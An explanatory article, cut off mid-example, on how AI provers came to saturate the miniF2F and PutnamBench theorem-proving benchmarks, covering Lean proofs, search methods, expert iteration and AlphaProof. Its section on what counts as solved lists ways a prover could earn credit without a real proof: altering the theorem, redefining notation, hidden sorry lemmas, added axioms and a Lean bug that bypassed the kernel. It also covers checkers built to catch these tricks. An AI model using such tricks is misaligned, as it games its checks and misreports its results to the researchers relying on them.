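# How AI Provers Saturated the miniF2F and PutnamBench Theorem-Proving Benchmarks

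## What the benchmarks contain and how a formal proof is scored

miniF2F and PutnamBench are two collections of competition mathematics problems that researchers use to measure how well AI systems prove theorems. Each problem is a formal statement: a theorem in the code of a proof assistant, with the proof left blank. A proof assistant is a program, such as Lean, Isabelle or Metamath, that checks mathematical proofs mechanically. The AI system under test, known as a prover, has to fill in the blank, and the proof assistant decides whether the result is valid. No human grades the work, and a proof that is almost right scores zero.

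Early scores on both benchmarks were low. *MINIF2F* (Zheng, Han and Polu, 2021) introduced the older benchmark and reported that its best prover solved 29.2% of the test problems. *PUTNAMBENCH* (Tsoukalas, Lee and colleagues, 2024) tested several systems on 640 undergraduate problems in Lean, and together they proved only one. In August 2026, the company Logical Intelligence reported proofs of all 672 problems then in PutnamBench (*Aleph prover*, 2026). *Scaling Lean Theorem Proving for Real-World Code Verification* (Ganguly, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2026) notes that recent systems have reached 100% on miniF2F. The meaning of these scores depends on which problems the benchmarks contain and what a checker accepts as a proof.

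### One problem, in English and in Lean

The one problem solved in 2024 is Putnam 1988 B1. The William Lowell Putnam Mathematical Competition is an exam for undergraduates in the United States and Canada, with two three-hour sessions of six problems each. The maximum score is 120 points, and the median is typically zero. B1, the first problem of the second session, is among the easiest the competition has ever set. Stated roughly in English, it asks for a proof that every composite number (a product ab, where a and b are integers of at least 2 and may be equal) can be written as xy + xz + yz + 1 for some positive integers x, y and z.

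UT Austin's *PutnamBench* website gives the Lean version and a proof by the language model GPT-4o. The comments after the double hyphens are not in the original, and Lean ignores them.

```
theorem putnam_1988_b1 :         -- the label of the problem
    ∀ a ≥ 2, ∀ b ≥ 2,            -- whatever the two factors are,
    ∃ x y z : ℤ,                 -- one can find three integers,
      x > 0 ∧ y > 0 ∧ z > 0 ∧    -- none of them zero or negative,
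      a * b =                    -- for which the composite number equals
      x * y + x * z + y * z + 1  -- this expression
    := by                        -- here the proof begins
  intro a ha b hb                -- name the factors and the assumptions
  use a - 1, b - 1, 1            -- pick the three integers
  constructor
  linarith                       -- the first is positive
  constructor
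  linarith                       -- so is the second
  constructor
  linarith                       -- and the third
  ring                           -- the two sides are equal
```

Everything before `:=` is the formal statement. In it, ∀ means "for all", ∃ means "there exist", ∧ means "and", and ℤ stands for the integers. So the theorem is that for all integers a and b of at least 2, there exist positive integers x, y and z with ab = xy + xz + yz + 1. The word `by` opens the proof. In the benchmark's file, it is followed only by `sorry`, Lean's placeholder for a missing proof.

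Each line after `by` is a tactic, a command that carries out one proof step. Lean keeps a list of goals, the statements still to prove, and tactics change that list until it is empty.

`intro a ha b hb` takes two arbitrary integers a and b and gives the names `ha` and `hb` to the assumptions a ≥ 2 and b ≥ 2. The remaining goal is to produce suitable x, y and z.

The line `use a - 1, b - 1, 1` supplies them, and it is the only line that requires an idea. With x = a − 1, y = b − 1 and z = 1, the right-hand side becomes (a − 1)(b − 1) + (a − 1) + (b − 1) + 1, which multiplies out to ab. For 6 = 2 × 3, this gives x = 1, y = 2 and z = 1, and 2 + 1 + 2 + 1 = 6.

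The goal now has four parts joined by "and": a − 1 > 0, b − 1 > 0, 1 > 0, and the equation. `constructor` splits off the first part, and `linarith`, an automatic solver for linear inequalities, proves it from the assumption a ≥ 2. The same two commands split off and prove the second part, then the third. `ring` proves the equation by expanding both sides and comparing them.

A wrong choice in the `use` line sinks the proof, however good the tactics are. COPRA, an early prover that asked GPT-4o for one step at a time, first tried 1, 1 and ab − 1 on a version of B1 for Coq, another proof assistant (its name is now Rocq). Those numbers are positive, but the right-hand side comes to 2ab. COPRA had to back up before it found 1, a − 1 and b − 1. The opposite failure is also common. In March 2025 the benchmark's lead author posted some newer attempts at B1 in the discussion thread Tsoukalas (2024),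 in *PutnamBench*, had opened on the Lean community's forum. OpenAI's o3-mini had exactly the right three values and still failed, because it wrote `use x, use y, use z` where Lean wants a single `use`, and `split`, which is the Lean 3 name for `constructor`. (Lean 4, the current version, does not run Lean 3 code.)

Ralph Furman argued in that thread that the Lean version is slightly easier than the English one, because it already writes the number as a product ab, which makes the substitution easier to see. He then tried the original wording on several models and found they did about as well.

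### The kernel and Mathlib

Tactics like `linarith` are programs, some of them complicated, and they can have bugs. Anyone can also write a new tactic. A Brown University lecture file, *LoVeXX ALookUnderTheHood Demo*, defines one that only deletes the list of remaining goals, which would seem to "prove" any statement.

The proof assistant's kernel protects against this. It is the small core that checks every inference and determines whether a proof is valid. Tactics build a proof term, a complete record of the argument in the assistant's basic language, and the kernel checks that term against the theorem. Rocq's manual describes the same division between tactics and kernel. It doesn't matter whether a language model guessed the proof or a buggy tactic stumbled on it. As *What is the kernel?* explains, a reader who trusts the kernel can ignore whatever went wrong during the search. Lean's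 kernel is small enough that other developers have written their own versions to cross-check it. Leonardo de Moura launched Lean at Microsoft Research in 2013 to combine a small trusted checker with powerful automation.

Mathlib is Lean's community library of definitions and proved theorems. It lets someone writing a formal statement use "continuously differentiable" or "determinant" without first constructing the concept, and it lets a prover cite known results. Gaps in Mathlib also limit what a benchmark can contain. When Tsoukalas announced PutnamBench, Eric Wieser, a regular on the forum, said the first problem he clicked on exposed an obvious hole in Mathlib, which had nothing on the area of a triangle.

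### miniF2F

The "F2F" in miniF2F stands for "formal-to-formal", meaning that the prover both receives and returns formal code. Zheng and his co-authors took the name and the idea from the IMO Grand Challenge, a proposal to build an AI that wins gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) with formal input and output. They wrote 488 statements by hand and split them at random into a test set and a validation set of 244 each, keeping the same mix of sources in both.

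| Source | Problems in each half |
|---|---|
| IMO | 20 |
| AIME (US invitational exam) | 15 |
| AMC (US school contests) | 45 |
| MATH dataset, algebra | 70 |
| MATH dataset, number theory | 60 |
| Custom exercises (algebra, number theory, induction) | 34 |
| Total | 244 |

More than half of miniF2F's problems come from MATH, a collection of 12,500 high-school competition problems written in ordinary language and rated from 1 to 5 for difficulty. miniF2F samples all five levels, so it includes many easy problems. One baseline in the 2021 paper uses no machine learning. It repeatedly tries a fixed list of 17 tactics in order of priority, and it solved 44 of the 244 test problems. A prover that scores 18% on miniF2F has therefore only matched Lean's built-in automation. The 20 IMO problems are at the hard end of the benchmark, and the easier MATH problems do not prepare a prover for them.

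A typical problem of middling difficulty is problem 11 of the 2000 AMC 12. Two non-zero real numbers a and b satisfy ab = a − b, and the student has to pick a possible value of a/b + b/a − ab from five options. The Lean version states that the value is 2, and the prover has to prove it. miniF2F usually handles "find the answer" questions this way, which makes some of them easier.

The benchmark was meant to compare proof assistants as well as provers, so its first release covered Metamath and Lean in full and Isabelle and HOL Light in part. Even simple exercises can take hundreds of steps to prove in Metamath, which has no tactics, whereas the AMC problem takes a handful of commands in Lean. Zheng and colleagues wanted statements that most of the systems could express, and in 2021 few of the libraries had much geometry or combinatorics, so the benchmark covers algebra, number theory and inequalities.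 They also discarded word problems that were difficult mainly because they had to be translated into code. They recognised the risk that researchers who tune their provers on miniF2F might drift towards the subjects it contains.

miniF2F now exists in several versions. The original plan was to freeze each version and permit only corrections, but the Lean part was written in Lean 3, and after the community moved it to Lean 4, several groups corrected different problems in different copies. In a May 2025 forum discussion, *DeepSeek-Prover V2 TODO List*, Rute (2025) called the situation "a huge mess". Most of the leading results then used a copy from the group Numina, which still had many false statements. The company Harmonic had a cleaner copy but had moved problems between the test and validation halves. Within hours, another forum member, Justin Asher, created another version by putting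 Harmonic's statements back into the original halves. Two miniF2F percentages are strictly comparable only if they come from the same copy and the same half.

### PutnamBench

Tsoukalas and his co-authors at the University of Texas at Austin wanted a harder benchmark that provers could not have seen. Two doctoral students and five undergraduates wrote the statements by hand over several months, taking about 25 minutes per problem in each language, and a second person checked every statement. At its release in July 2024, *PutnamBench* had the same 640 problems in Lean 4 and Isabelle, and 412 in Coq. The problems come from the Putnam competitions from 1962 to 2023, according to the conference slides.

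PutnamBench covers more areas of mathematics than miniF2F. Algebra (253 problems) and analysis (226) are the most common, followed by number theory (107), geometry (68) and linear algebra (51), with smaller numbers in abstract algebra, combinatorics, probability and set theory. The counts add up to more than 640 because some problems have several labels. The main difference from miniF2F is analysis, since limits, integrals and derivatives hardly appear in olympiad problems. Geometry and probability are still less represented than in the real competition, again because the libraries lacked the definitions.

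Tsoukalas and colleagues published the PutnamBench statements without proofs, and they searched the existing repositories of formal mathematics without finding any for these problems. The few proofs their own tests produced appear only as examples. In miniF2F, some statements come with a proof. Leaving proofs out keeps a model from memorizing them in training, although it can still learn the ideas from English solutions, which have been in print for decades. But without formal proofs, nobody had shown that the statements were provable as written, and some of them were not.

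The number of problems has changed since 2024, mostly through additions such as the 2024 competition problems. The counts below are for the Lean version, on which nearly all later provers are evaluated.

| Date | Problems in Lean | Solved at the time |
|---|---|---|
| July 2024 | 640 | 1 |
| March 2025 | 657 | 8 (Self-Play Theorem Prover) |
| Later in 2025 | 660 | 462 (Hilbert), then 500 (Aleph) |
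| December 2025 | 672 | 637 (Aleph) |
| August 2026 | 672 | 672 (Aleph) |

Hilbert is a prover from Apple and the University of California, San Diego, and Aleph belongs to Logical Intelligence. The company's reports compare scores based on different numbers of problems. Logical Intelligence's *Aleph prover* gives a score of 500 of 660 (76%), while the update, Logical Intelligence's *Aleph prover* (2025), compares 637 of 672 (95%) with a previous best of 462 of 660 (70%). Twelve extra problems cannot explain a gap of that size, but they matter a good deal near the top of the table. The wording of the problems also changes. Aleph found 28 faulty statements while working on the benchmark, and the dataset now includes the corrected versions.

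### What counts as solved

A proof solves a benchmark problem if it proves the original statement unchanged, has no gaps, uses only permitted axioms, and passes the kernel's check. Each condition rules out a way to get credit without proving the statement.

First, a prover that can edit the file could replace the theorem with an easier one. Ganguly and colleagues, whose prover solved 669 of the 672 Putnam problems, froze everything in the file up to the end of the theorem's statement and let the prover write only what follows. Freezing the text is not quite enough, because Lean users can redefine notation so that the same characters may stand for a different claim.

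Lean gives a warning if a proof contains `sorry`. But if the main theorem's proof is complete and cites a lemma whose own proof is `sorry`, the editor still shows blue check marks beside the main theorem, as The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* explains. The command `#print axioms` exposes such gaps by listing every axiom a theorem depends on, whether directly or through its lemmas. A gap anywhere in the chain appears in that list as the axiom `sorryAx`.

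The same list shows whether a proof meets the third condition. Lean's standard logic has three axioms: statements that imply each other are equal, an element can be chosen from any non-empty type, and related elements become equal in the quotient. If a prover could add its own axiom, it could declare the theorem an axiom and prove it in one line.

Two tools apply these rules automatically. Comparator, from the Lean developers, takes a Challenge file, in which a trusted person states the theorem with `sorry` in place of a proof, and a Solution file from the prover. It compiles both in a sandbox so that hostile code cannot tamper with the Challenge. It then compares every definition that the theorem's statement uses, which catches the notation trick. It also checks the axioms against the permitted list and replays the solution through the kernel. According to the *Comparator* page on Reservoir,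 Lean's package index, the tool can also run a second, independently written kernel. SafeVerify does a similar comparison on files that Lean has already compiled, but has no sandbox of its own. The PutnamBench leaderboard has used it for some submissions, according to Reservoir's *SafeVerify* page.

The Lean Language Reference now puts unreviewed AI-generated proofs in the same category as deliberately deceptive ones and recommends Comparator for both. For much of the period in which scores rose, checking was less strict. Rute counted at least three proofs by the model DeepSeek-Prover-V2 that compiled in 2025 only because a bug in Lean's front end kept them from reaching the kernel. At the end of that year, Rute (2025) asked *Does anyone use Comparator?* and got few positive answers. Thomas Zhu replied for Seed-Prover, one of the strongest provers of the time, that his team checked for errors,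 `sorry` warnings and extra axioms, then confirmed for its final results that the proved theorem matched the original. These checks cover all the conditions for an honest proof but protect less than Comparator does against a deliberately deceptive one. Lean's own newer leaderboard runs Comparator on every solution.

The choice of permitted axioms can by itself change a score. Some provers use `native_decide`, a tactic that settles a calculation by running compiled code, so the proof depends on Lean's compiler as well as its kernel. In *ProofGate*, Yang, Satarla and Marripalapu audited 197 published miniF2F test proofs by Kimina-Prover-72B. All of them pass if the compiler is trusted, and 186 pass under the strict three-axiom rule. The difference of eleven proofs is 4.5 percentage points on the 244-problem test set.

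The two benchmarks also differ in who checks the proofs. PutnamBench's authors check those submitted to it. When DeepSeek announced 49 solved problems in April 2025, Tsoukalas asked for the proofs so that he could validate them before listing the score, replying in the thread Jiang (2025) had started, *DeepSeek-Prover V2*. miniF2F has never had a submission process, so developers check and publish their own results. Neither kind of check can establish whether a Lean statement means the same thing as the English problem.

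Most provers produce different output each time they run, so papers report pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of k independent attempts produces an accepted proof. The score can only rise as k grows, and published values of k range from 1 into the thousands.

A benchmark is saturated when top scores are so close to the maximum that it no longer separates strong systems. One problem is worth 0.4 percentage points on the miniF2F test set and 0.15 on PutnamBench. The best miniF2F score in 2025 was 99.6%, or 243 of 244 problems, and Ganguly and colleagues reached 669 of 672 on PutnamBench.

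## Searching for a proof one step at a time

The first provers tested on miniF2F built a proof one tactic at a time. A language model read the current goal and proposed several tactics, Lean ran them, and a search program picked the goal to work on next. Lean rejects illegal steps immediately, so much of the work on these provers went into avoiding legal steps that don't lead to a proof.

### Best-first search

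Polu and Sutskever (2020), in *Generative Language Modeling for Automated Theorem Proving*, introduced GPT-f, an OpenAI language model that proposes proof steps. Its search keeps a queue of open goals, which at the start holds only the theorem itself, and repeats a short loop:

1. Take the goal with the best score from the queue.
2. Sample several tactics for it from the model.
3. Run each tactic in the proof assistant and discard those that fail.
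4. Score the new goals and add them to the queue.

Each pass through the loop is called an expansion, and GPT-f had 128 per attempt. A goal's score is the sum of the logarithms of the probabilities the model gave the tactics leading to it. Suppose the model gives one opening tactic a probability of 0.5 and another 0.3, and the best continuation after the first is again 0.5. The goal two steps down then has a combined probability of 0.25, so the search expands the goal reached by the 0.3 opening first. Because every extra step lowers the score, this method protects the search against a bad opening but makes long proofs hard to reach.

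Zheng and colleagues ran this kind of search for their 2021 baselines. Their baseline without machine learning, called tidy, ordered its queue by the priority of the last tactic applied.

| Prover on miniF2F-test | pass@1 | pass@8 | Average proof length |
|---|---|---|---|
| tidy, Lean | 18.0% | – | 1.8 steps |
| GPT-f, Lean | 24.6% | 29.2% | 2.5 steps |
| GPT-f, Metamath | 1.3% | 1.6% | 20.3 steps |

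Tidy gives the same result every time, apart from timeouts, so repeated attempts don't help. It solved 23 problems with a single expansion and 44 with eight, but still only 44 with 128. GPT-f in Lean solved all the problems that tidy did and more, but it rarely solved any that needed more than two non-trivial steps.

The gap between Lean and Metamath is much larger than the gap between GPT-f and tidy. Zheng and colleagues used models of the same size, with comparable training compute and identical search budgets, and they attribute the difference mainly to Lean's tactics. Their example is the theorem that a² + b² = 2 implies ab ≤ 1. GPT-f proved it in Lean with one tactic:

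```
nlinarith [sq_nonneg a, sq_nonneg b, sq_nonneg (a - b)]
```

`nlinarith` is an automatic solver for nonlinear inequalities, and the brackets hold hints, which are extra facts it can use. Here the hints are that a², b² and (a − b)² are not negative. The last is the useful one, because multiplying out (a − b)² ≥ 0 gives 2ab ≤ a² + b², and the right-hand side is 2. Tidy also has `nlinarith` on its list, but it calls the solver without hints and fails. The fact that (a − b)² ≥ 0 appears nowhere in the theorem, so a model has to generate it. In Metamath the same argument takes a long chain of small rewrites, and GPT-f never found such a chain.

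The comparison doesn't completely isolate the effect of tactics, because the two systems also have different libraries and so different training data. But tidy, which uses no learning, solved more than ten times as many problems as GPT-f did in Metamath, and it is hard to see what besides Lean's tactics could explain that. A miniF2F score in Lean therefore measures a model together with Lean's solvers.

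### Expert iteration

Human-written Lean proofs were scarce, and Mathlib contains few competition exercises. Polu, Han and colleagues (2022), in *Formal Mathematics Statement Curriculum Learning*, made more training data by having the prover learn from its own successes. This is expert iteration: search for proofs, retrain on those that check, and search again. The procedure runs as follows:

1. Train a language model with 774 million parameters on the tactics in Mathlib's human-written proofs. This is the base model, θ₀.
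2. Search once with θ₀ for a proof of each of about 25,000 Mathlib theorems. Train θ₀ on the successful searches, so that it predicts the next tactic and also how long the remaining proof will be. The result is θ₁.
3. Search with the newest model on a large set of statements, and add the proofs it finds to a growing collection without duplicates.
4. Go back to θ₀ and train it, for a single pass, on the Mathlib proofs and the whole collection. This gives the next model.
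5. Repeat steps 3 and 4. Polu and colleagues stopped at θ₉.

Steps 1 and 2 are the bootstrapping. They are necessary because an untrained model would produce no valid proofs to learn from.

The length prediction replaces the summed log-probabilities as the score in the queue. For each goal g, the model spreads its probability over eleven buckets. Bucket 0 means that no proof turned up, bucket 1 means a proof of more than 20 tactics, and buckets 2 to 10 stand for shorter and shorter proofs. With p_b as the probability of bucket b, the value of the goal is

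v(g) = (0·p₀ + 1·p₁ + 2·p₂ + … + 10·p₁₀) / 10

A goal gets a value of 1 if the model puts all its probability on bucket 10, for very short proofs, and 0 if it puts it all on bucket 0, for hopeless goals. An even split between the two gives 0.5. (The published formula divides by 11, the number of buckets, but the example next to it only works with 10.) In training, goals that a successful search visited but did not prove count as bucket 0, although some of them are surely provable.

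Moving from θ₀ to θ₁ and guiding the search with the new score raised pass@1 from 46.7% to 56.3% on held-out Mathlib theorems, but only from 28.4% to 28.5% on the validation half of miniF2F. At first, hardly any of what the model had learned about proof length in Mathlib carried over to competition problems.

The loop also needs statements of suitable difficulty, because theorems that are too hard stay unproved. A chess program that learns by playing against itself always has an opponent of its own strength, but a prover has no equivalent. Polu and colleagues therefore supplied a curriculum of unproved statements ranging from easy to hard, so that training on the easy ones would bring slightly harder ones within reach. They tested the idea on 5,600 machine-generated inequalities, which combine well-known inequalities up to six levels deep. Expert iteration proved six of the inequalities at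 the deepest level, while a search that never retrained the model proved none of them, however many attempts it made. To prepare for miniF2F, the team also wrote 327 competition exercises in Lean by hand, and the prover eventually solved 100 of them.

To test whether retraining helps more than using the same compute to search longer, the team compared expert iteration with a search-only version on held-out Mathlib theorems. They counted the compute that expert iteration uses for training as extra search for the search-only version. Expert iteration improved clearly faster. The team extrapolated the effect of the extra search from a fitted curve instead of running it, but the difference in slope is large.

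The gains on miniF2F were more modest. The final model proved 29.6% of the test problems at pass@1, 34.5% at pass@8 and 36.6% at pass@64. θ₁ had proved 33.6% at pass@64. On the validation half, which the team used to track progress, pass@64 rose from 41.2% to 47.3%. The full run used about as much computing as one Nvidia A100 data-centre chip can do in 2,000 days. The model still could not reliably chain more than two or three non-trivial steps.

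### Closing every branch

A tactic can replace one goal with several. To prove that n ≤ m implies n + k ≤ m + k, a prover can use induction on k, but it must then prove two subgoals, the case k = 0 and the step from k to k + 1. A finished proof is therefore a tree, in which each goal has one tactic, each tactic leads to zero or more subgoals, and every branch ends in a tactic that leaves nothing to prove. The prover can choose any tactic that applies to a goal, but it has to prove all the subgoals that tactic creates. Mistakes also do more damage than in chess, where a weak move often leaves a playable position. A legal tactic can turn a provable goal into an unprovable one, and any search below that point is wasted.

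At Meta, Lample, Lachaux and colleagues (2022) designed a search around this structure in *HyperTree Proof Search for Neural Theorem Proving*. The search starts at the theorem and picks a tactic at each goal, balancing the model's probability for that tactic with the tactic's results so far. When a tactic produces several subgoals, the search follows all of them, so it selects a partial tree instead of a single path. It then expands the unexplored goals at the ends of the branches and passes values back up to the theorem.

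A proved goal has value 1, and a goal at which every proposed tactic failed has value 0. For any other goal at the end of a branch, a critic (a second output of the same network) estimates the probability that the prover can prove it. The value of a goal higher up is the product of the values of its subgoals. Suppose a theorem splits into A and B, and A splits into one part that is already proved and another that the critic estimates at 0.1. Then A has value 1 × 0.1 = 0.1. If B has value 0.8, the theorem has value 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.08, which is low because A is unlikely to be proved, however promising B is. For each tactic, the search keeps the average of these values over all its visits, and it favors tactics with higher averages on later visits.

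Multiplying the values assumes that the subgoals are independent, an assumption Lample and colleagues make for simplicity. In Lean, two subgoals sometimes share a blank that the proof has to fill in later, and filling it in for one also fills it in for the other. The search keeps such subgoals together.

Lample's team also trained their model differently from Polu and colleagues, updating it continuously while searches were running instead of in rounds. With the same 327 exercises as a curriculum, their prover reached 38.9% on miniF2F-test at pass@64 after 230 A100-days and 40.6% after 1,620. Their best test result, 41.0%, came from a run that trained on the validation statements without their proofs. That run also solved 58.6% of the validation problems, but this figure counts every problem solved during training, so it isn't comparable with a score on unseen problems.

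Part of the improvement over 36.6% came from training on synthetic theorems rather than from the tree search. Without them, the score fell from 41.0% to 38.5%. In Metamath, removing the critic lowered pass@8 on held-out theorems from 57.4% to 52.2%.

### Back to a simple queue

Three years later, a ByteDance team argued that a critic was unnecessary. Xin, Xi and colleagues (2025), in *BFS-Prover*, went back to the queue ordered by log-probabilities and changed the score so that it penalises long proofs less. For a goal reached by L tactics with probabilities p₁ to p_L, it is

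score = (log p₁ + log p₂ + … + log p_L) / L^α

With α = 0 this is GPT-f's old score, and with α = 1 it is the average log-probability per tactic. For example, under the old score, a goal reached by ten tactics with probability 0.8 each gets −2.2, and a goal reached by a single tactic with probability 0.2 gets −1.6. The search therefore expands the shallow goal first, even though every step towards the deep one had a high probability. With α = 0.5 the deep goal gets −0.7 and is expanded first.

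The rest of the method is expert iteration on a much larger scale, with a model of 7 billion parameters and about 900,000 unproved statements, many of them machine translations of ordinary problems into Lean. In each round the team first removed the statements that the prover could solve with its most probable tactics, and left those easy proofs out of the training data. They also trained the model on pairs of tactics for the same goal, one from the finished proof and one that caused a Lean error, which moves probability from the bad tactic to the good one. In a sample comparison of an earlier and a later round, the average proof grew from 10.2 tactics to 16.7. GPT-f's proofs in 2021 had averaged 2.5.

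BFS-Prover solved 70.8% of miniF2F-test with 2,048 searches per problem, and 72.95% when the team pooled the results for three values of α. The best earlier prover in their comparison, HunyuanProver, used a critic and reached 68.4%. Because these systems differ in model and training data as well as search, the result shows that a prover can reach this level without a critic, but not that critics don't help. Increasing the number of searches from 64 to 2,048 raised BFS-Prover's score only from 65.0% to 70.8%.

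One of BFS-Prover's proofs shows how much still depended on Lean's solvers. Problem 2 of the 1964 IMO is to prove an inequality between the sides of a triangle. In 2022 it was one of two IMO-based problems that only the fully trained model of Polu and colleagues could solve. BFS-Prover's proof is a single call to the solver `nlinarith`, with the squares of the three differences between the sides as hints.

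A second version followed in September 2025. Xin, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling up Multi-Turn Off-Policy RL …*, trained on about 3 million statements and found that expert iteration eventually stalls because the model settles into a few kinds of proof. To fix this, they had the current prover solve all the old problems again, kept only the most informative steps of the new and often shorter proofs, and trained a fresh model on those steps. The score dropped at first, then passed its old peak. With a larger model and a separate planner that proposes intermediate lemmas, the system reached 95.08% on miniF2F-test.

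### AlphaProof

Google DeepMind's AlphaProof took the tree search with a critic much further. A version of it contributed to a silver-medal score on the 2024 IMO problems, and the full method appeared a year later in *Nature*, in *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (Hubert, Mehta et al., 2025). AlphaProof's network has 3 billion parameters, which was small for the time. DeepMind trained it first on code and mathematical text, then on 300,000 steps from Mathlib proofs.

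Most of the learning came afterwards, from the prover's own attempts. A version of Google's Gemini model translated about 1 million ordinary problems into about 80 million Lean statements, producing several versions of each problem. Many translations were wrong, but this did little harm because the system randomly chose whether to try to prove or disprove each statement, and it could still practice on a mistranslated problem. According to the supplement by Hubert and colleagues, attempts started with a limit of 250 search steps, and each failure raised the limit for the next attempt by 17%, up to 16,000. Every verified proof or disproof became training data. This stage would have taken a single TPU, Google's AI chip, about 80,000 days, and the translation another 100,000.

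The search differs from Lample's in what it estimates. AlphaProof's network predicts how many tactics are still needed, and when a goal splits, the longest branch sets the value. If one subgoal needs 3 more tactics and the other 12, the goal counts as 12 steps from done. This rewards tactics that split a problem into parts of similar difficulty. Among unproved subgoals, the search leans towards the one that looks hardest, which makes sense because all of them have to close. Among tactics for a single goal, it picks the tactic a with the highest value of

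Q(a) + c · π(a) · √N / (n(a) + 1)

Q(a) is 1 if one step remains and shrinks by 1% for each further step. π(a) is based on the network's probability for the tactic, n(a) is the number of times the search has chosen it, N is the sum of these counts over all tactics at that goal, and c sets the weight of exploration. The second term shrinks each time the search picks a, so the search eventually tries the tactics it has neglected.

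For problems that resist a long search, AlphaProof keeps learning during the test. Gemini writes hundreds of thousands of variants of the one problem, such as special cases, generalisations and possible lemmas. A copy of the network then trains on these variants and on the original, with the same method as in the main training, until it finds a proof or the budget runs out. The cost is enormous, as the scores by compute show:

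| Average compute per problem | miniF2F-test | PutnamBench, 189 held-out problems |
|---|---|---|
| Search, 2 TPU-minutes | 96.3% | 27.9% |
| Search, 12 TPU-hours | 97.7% | 39.4% |
| Test-time learning, 50 TPU-days | 97.5% | 45.5% |
| Test-time learning, 500 TPU-days | 99.6% | 56.1% |

The search in the last row used 360,000 times as much compute per problem as the search in the first. With it, the prover solved eight more problems on miniF2F and doubled its score on PutnamBench. By the time of this paper, miniF2F scores barely differed between a two-minute search and more than a year of computing on one chip.

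The miniF2F scores come from DeepMind's own corrected copy of the benchmark, so they aren't strictly comparable with those of earlier provers. The PutnamBench figure covers only problems from even-numbered years since 1990, because the training set included statements from the other years. The team also kept Lean proofs of the test problems out of the training data, although the web text in that data may have included ordinary-language solutions. On the same 189 problems, published proofs covered 5.3% for DeepSeek-Prover-V2, a model that writes whole proofs. AlphaProof's results varied by subject, from 66.7% in number theory and 64.3% in analysis to 35.0% in geometry, which had only 20 problems.

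Few groups could afford to repeat this. *REAP* (Wang, Ren and colleagues, 2026) describes an open system built along the same lines with a 1.7-billion-parameter model. Reinforcement learning used about 25,000 problems and 60 A100-days. The system reached 79.9% on miniF2F-test at pass@32 but solved only 21 of 660 PutnamBench problems, or 3%. It also relies on a separate 8-billion-parameter model to find relevant Mathlib theorems. With simpler built-in retrieval, the miniF2F score fell to 75.8% or 67.6%, depending on the method. Removing the critic had less effect, reducing the number of miniF2F problems solved from 195 to 193 and making the proofs slightly longer.

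Wang and colleagues also recorded how the proofs changed during training. On 151 problems that the model could solve at every stage, the average proof shrank from 21.7 steps to 5.2. The median step grew from 19 characters to 66, and Lean took more than three times as long to run each step. Training rewarded proofs with few steps, and the model learned to combine several tactics into one step.

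## Turning informal proofs into formal ones in Isabelle

GPT-f and its step-by-step successors learned mostly from formal proofs, which were scarce. The Archive of Formal Proofs, a library for the proof assistant Isabelle and one of the largest of its kind, held about 180 megabytes of text in 2022. Mathematics in ordinary language is far more plentiful, and from 2022 several groups looked for ways to use it. They worked in Isabelle, partly because it has an unusually good tool for filling in the small steps that an ordinary proof leaves out.

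### Sledgehammer

That tool is Sledgehammer. Even a short proof step may depend on a few facts buried somewhere in a library, and the Archive has more than 200,000 theorems. Jiang, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Thor*, describe how Sledgehammer finds the right ones:

1. It takes the current goal and hundreds of possibly relevant facts, and translates them into a format that outside automatic provers such as E, Vampire and Z3 can read.
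2. The outside provers search for a proof within a time limit.
3. If one succeeds, Sledgehammer notes which facts the proof used and builds a new proof from them inside Isabelle.
4. Isabelle's kernel checks the new proof.

Sledgehammer's outside provers therefore only narrow down which facts a proof needs. For the claim that 2 divides a whenever 4 divides a, Sledgehammer returns the line `by (meson dvd_trans even_numeral)`. This line uses `meson`, one of Isabelle's own proof methods, to prove the claim from the facts that divisibility is transitive (`dvd_trans`) and that 4 is even (`even_numeral`).

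Sledgehammer proves few competition problems by itself. In *Draft, Sketch, and Prove*, Jiang, Welleck and colleagues (2022) gave it two minutes per problem, and it proved 10.4% of miniF2F-test. Trying 11 common tactics first raised this to 20.9%, close to the 18.0% of the tidy baseline in Lean.

### Thor and machine-translated problems

Thor is a best-first search prover like GPT-f, except that one of its possible steps is a call to Sledgehammer. Its 700-million-parameter language model was bad at citing library facts. Only 1.9% of the steps that cited library facts advanced the proof, compared with 28.2% of the steps without citations.

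Jiang and colleagues therefore edited the human-written proofs in the training data. If Sledgehammer could do a step, they replaced it with a marker meaning "call Sledgehammer". Such steps are easy to spot in Isabelle because they contain one of three keywords that only Sledgehammer produces. The model learned when a call was likely to work but didn't have to learn which facts to cite. A variant that learned both did slightly worse.

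On 3,000 theorems from the Archive, the model alone proved 39.0% and Sledgehammer alone proved 25.7%. One or the other proved 48.8%. Thor proved 57.0%, so at least 8.2% of the theorems needed both in the same proof. The benefit was smaller on miniF2F-test, where the pooled result was 27.5% and Thor reached 29.9% with up to 300 model queries per problem. Polu and colleagues got about the same pass@1 result from expert iteration in Lean, but used much more computation.

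Expert iteration also needs problems to train on, and writing them by hand is slow. The Thor team estimated 100 hours of human work for 300 problems. In *Autoformalization with Large Language Models*, Wu, Jiang and colleagues (2022) instead used Codex, an OpenAI model trained on code, to translate 3,908 training problems from MATH into Isabelle. They added the answer to each question so that there was a claim to prove. Isabelle accepted the syntax of 3,363 translations. Thor proved 782 of them, the team retrained it on those proofs, and the new version proved 1,011. After a second retraining, Thor's score on miniF2F-test had risen from 29.9% to 35.2%.

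When Wu and colleagues checked 150 of the translations by hand, only 38 were perfect. As with AlphaProof, the faulty ones were still usable for training.

### Draft, Sketch, and Prove on one problem

Wu's team used ordinary-language problems only to make training data, whereas Draft, Sketch, and Prove (DSP) uses an ordinary-language proof while working on a problem and needs no extra training. Problem 1 of the 1959 IMO, which is in miniF2F, illustrates the method. The task is to prove that (21n + 4)/(14n + 3) is irreducible for every natural number n, meaning that the greatest common divisor (gcd) of the numerator and denominator is 1.

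In the **draft** step, a person or a language model writes an informal proof. Here, Minerva, a Google model trained on mathematical text, used the Euclidean algorithm, which divides repeatedly and keeps the remainder. Dividing 21n + 4 by 14n + 3 leaves 7n + 1, and dividing 14n + 3 by 7n + 1 leaves 1, so the gcd is 1.

**Sketch.** Codex receives the problem in English and in Isabelle, the draft, and three worked examples. It writes a formal outline whose intermediate claims have no proofs yet. Slightly shortened, and with new comments, the outline for this problem is:

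```
theorem imo_1959_p1:
  fixes n :: nat                                 (* for a natural number n *)
  shows "gcd (21*n + 4) (14*n + 3) = 1"          (* the gcd is 1 *)
proof -
  have c0: "21*n + 4 = 1*(14*n + 3) + 7*n + 1"   (* gap 1: first division *)
  have c1: "14*n + 3 = 2*(7*n + 1) + 1"          (* gap 2: second division *)
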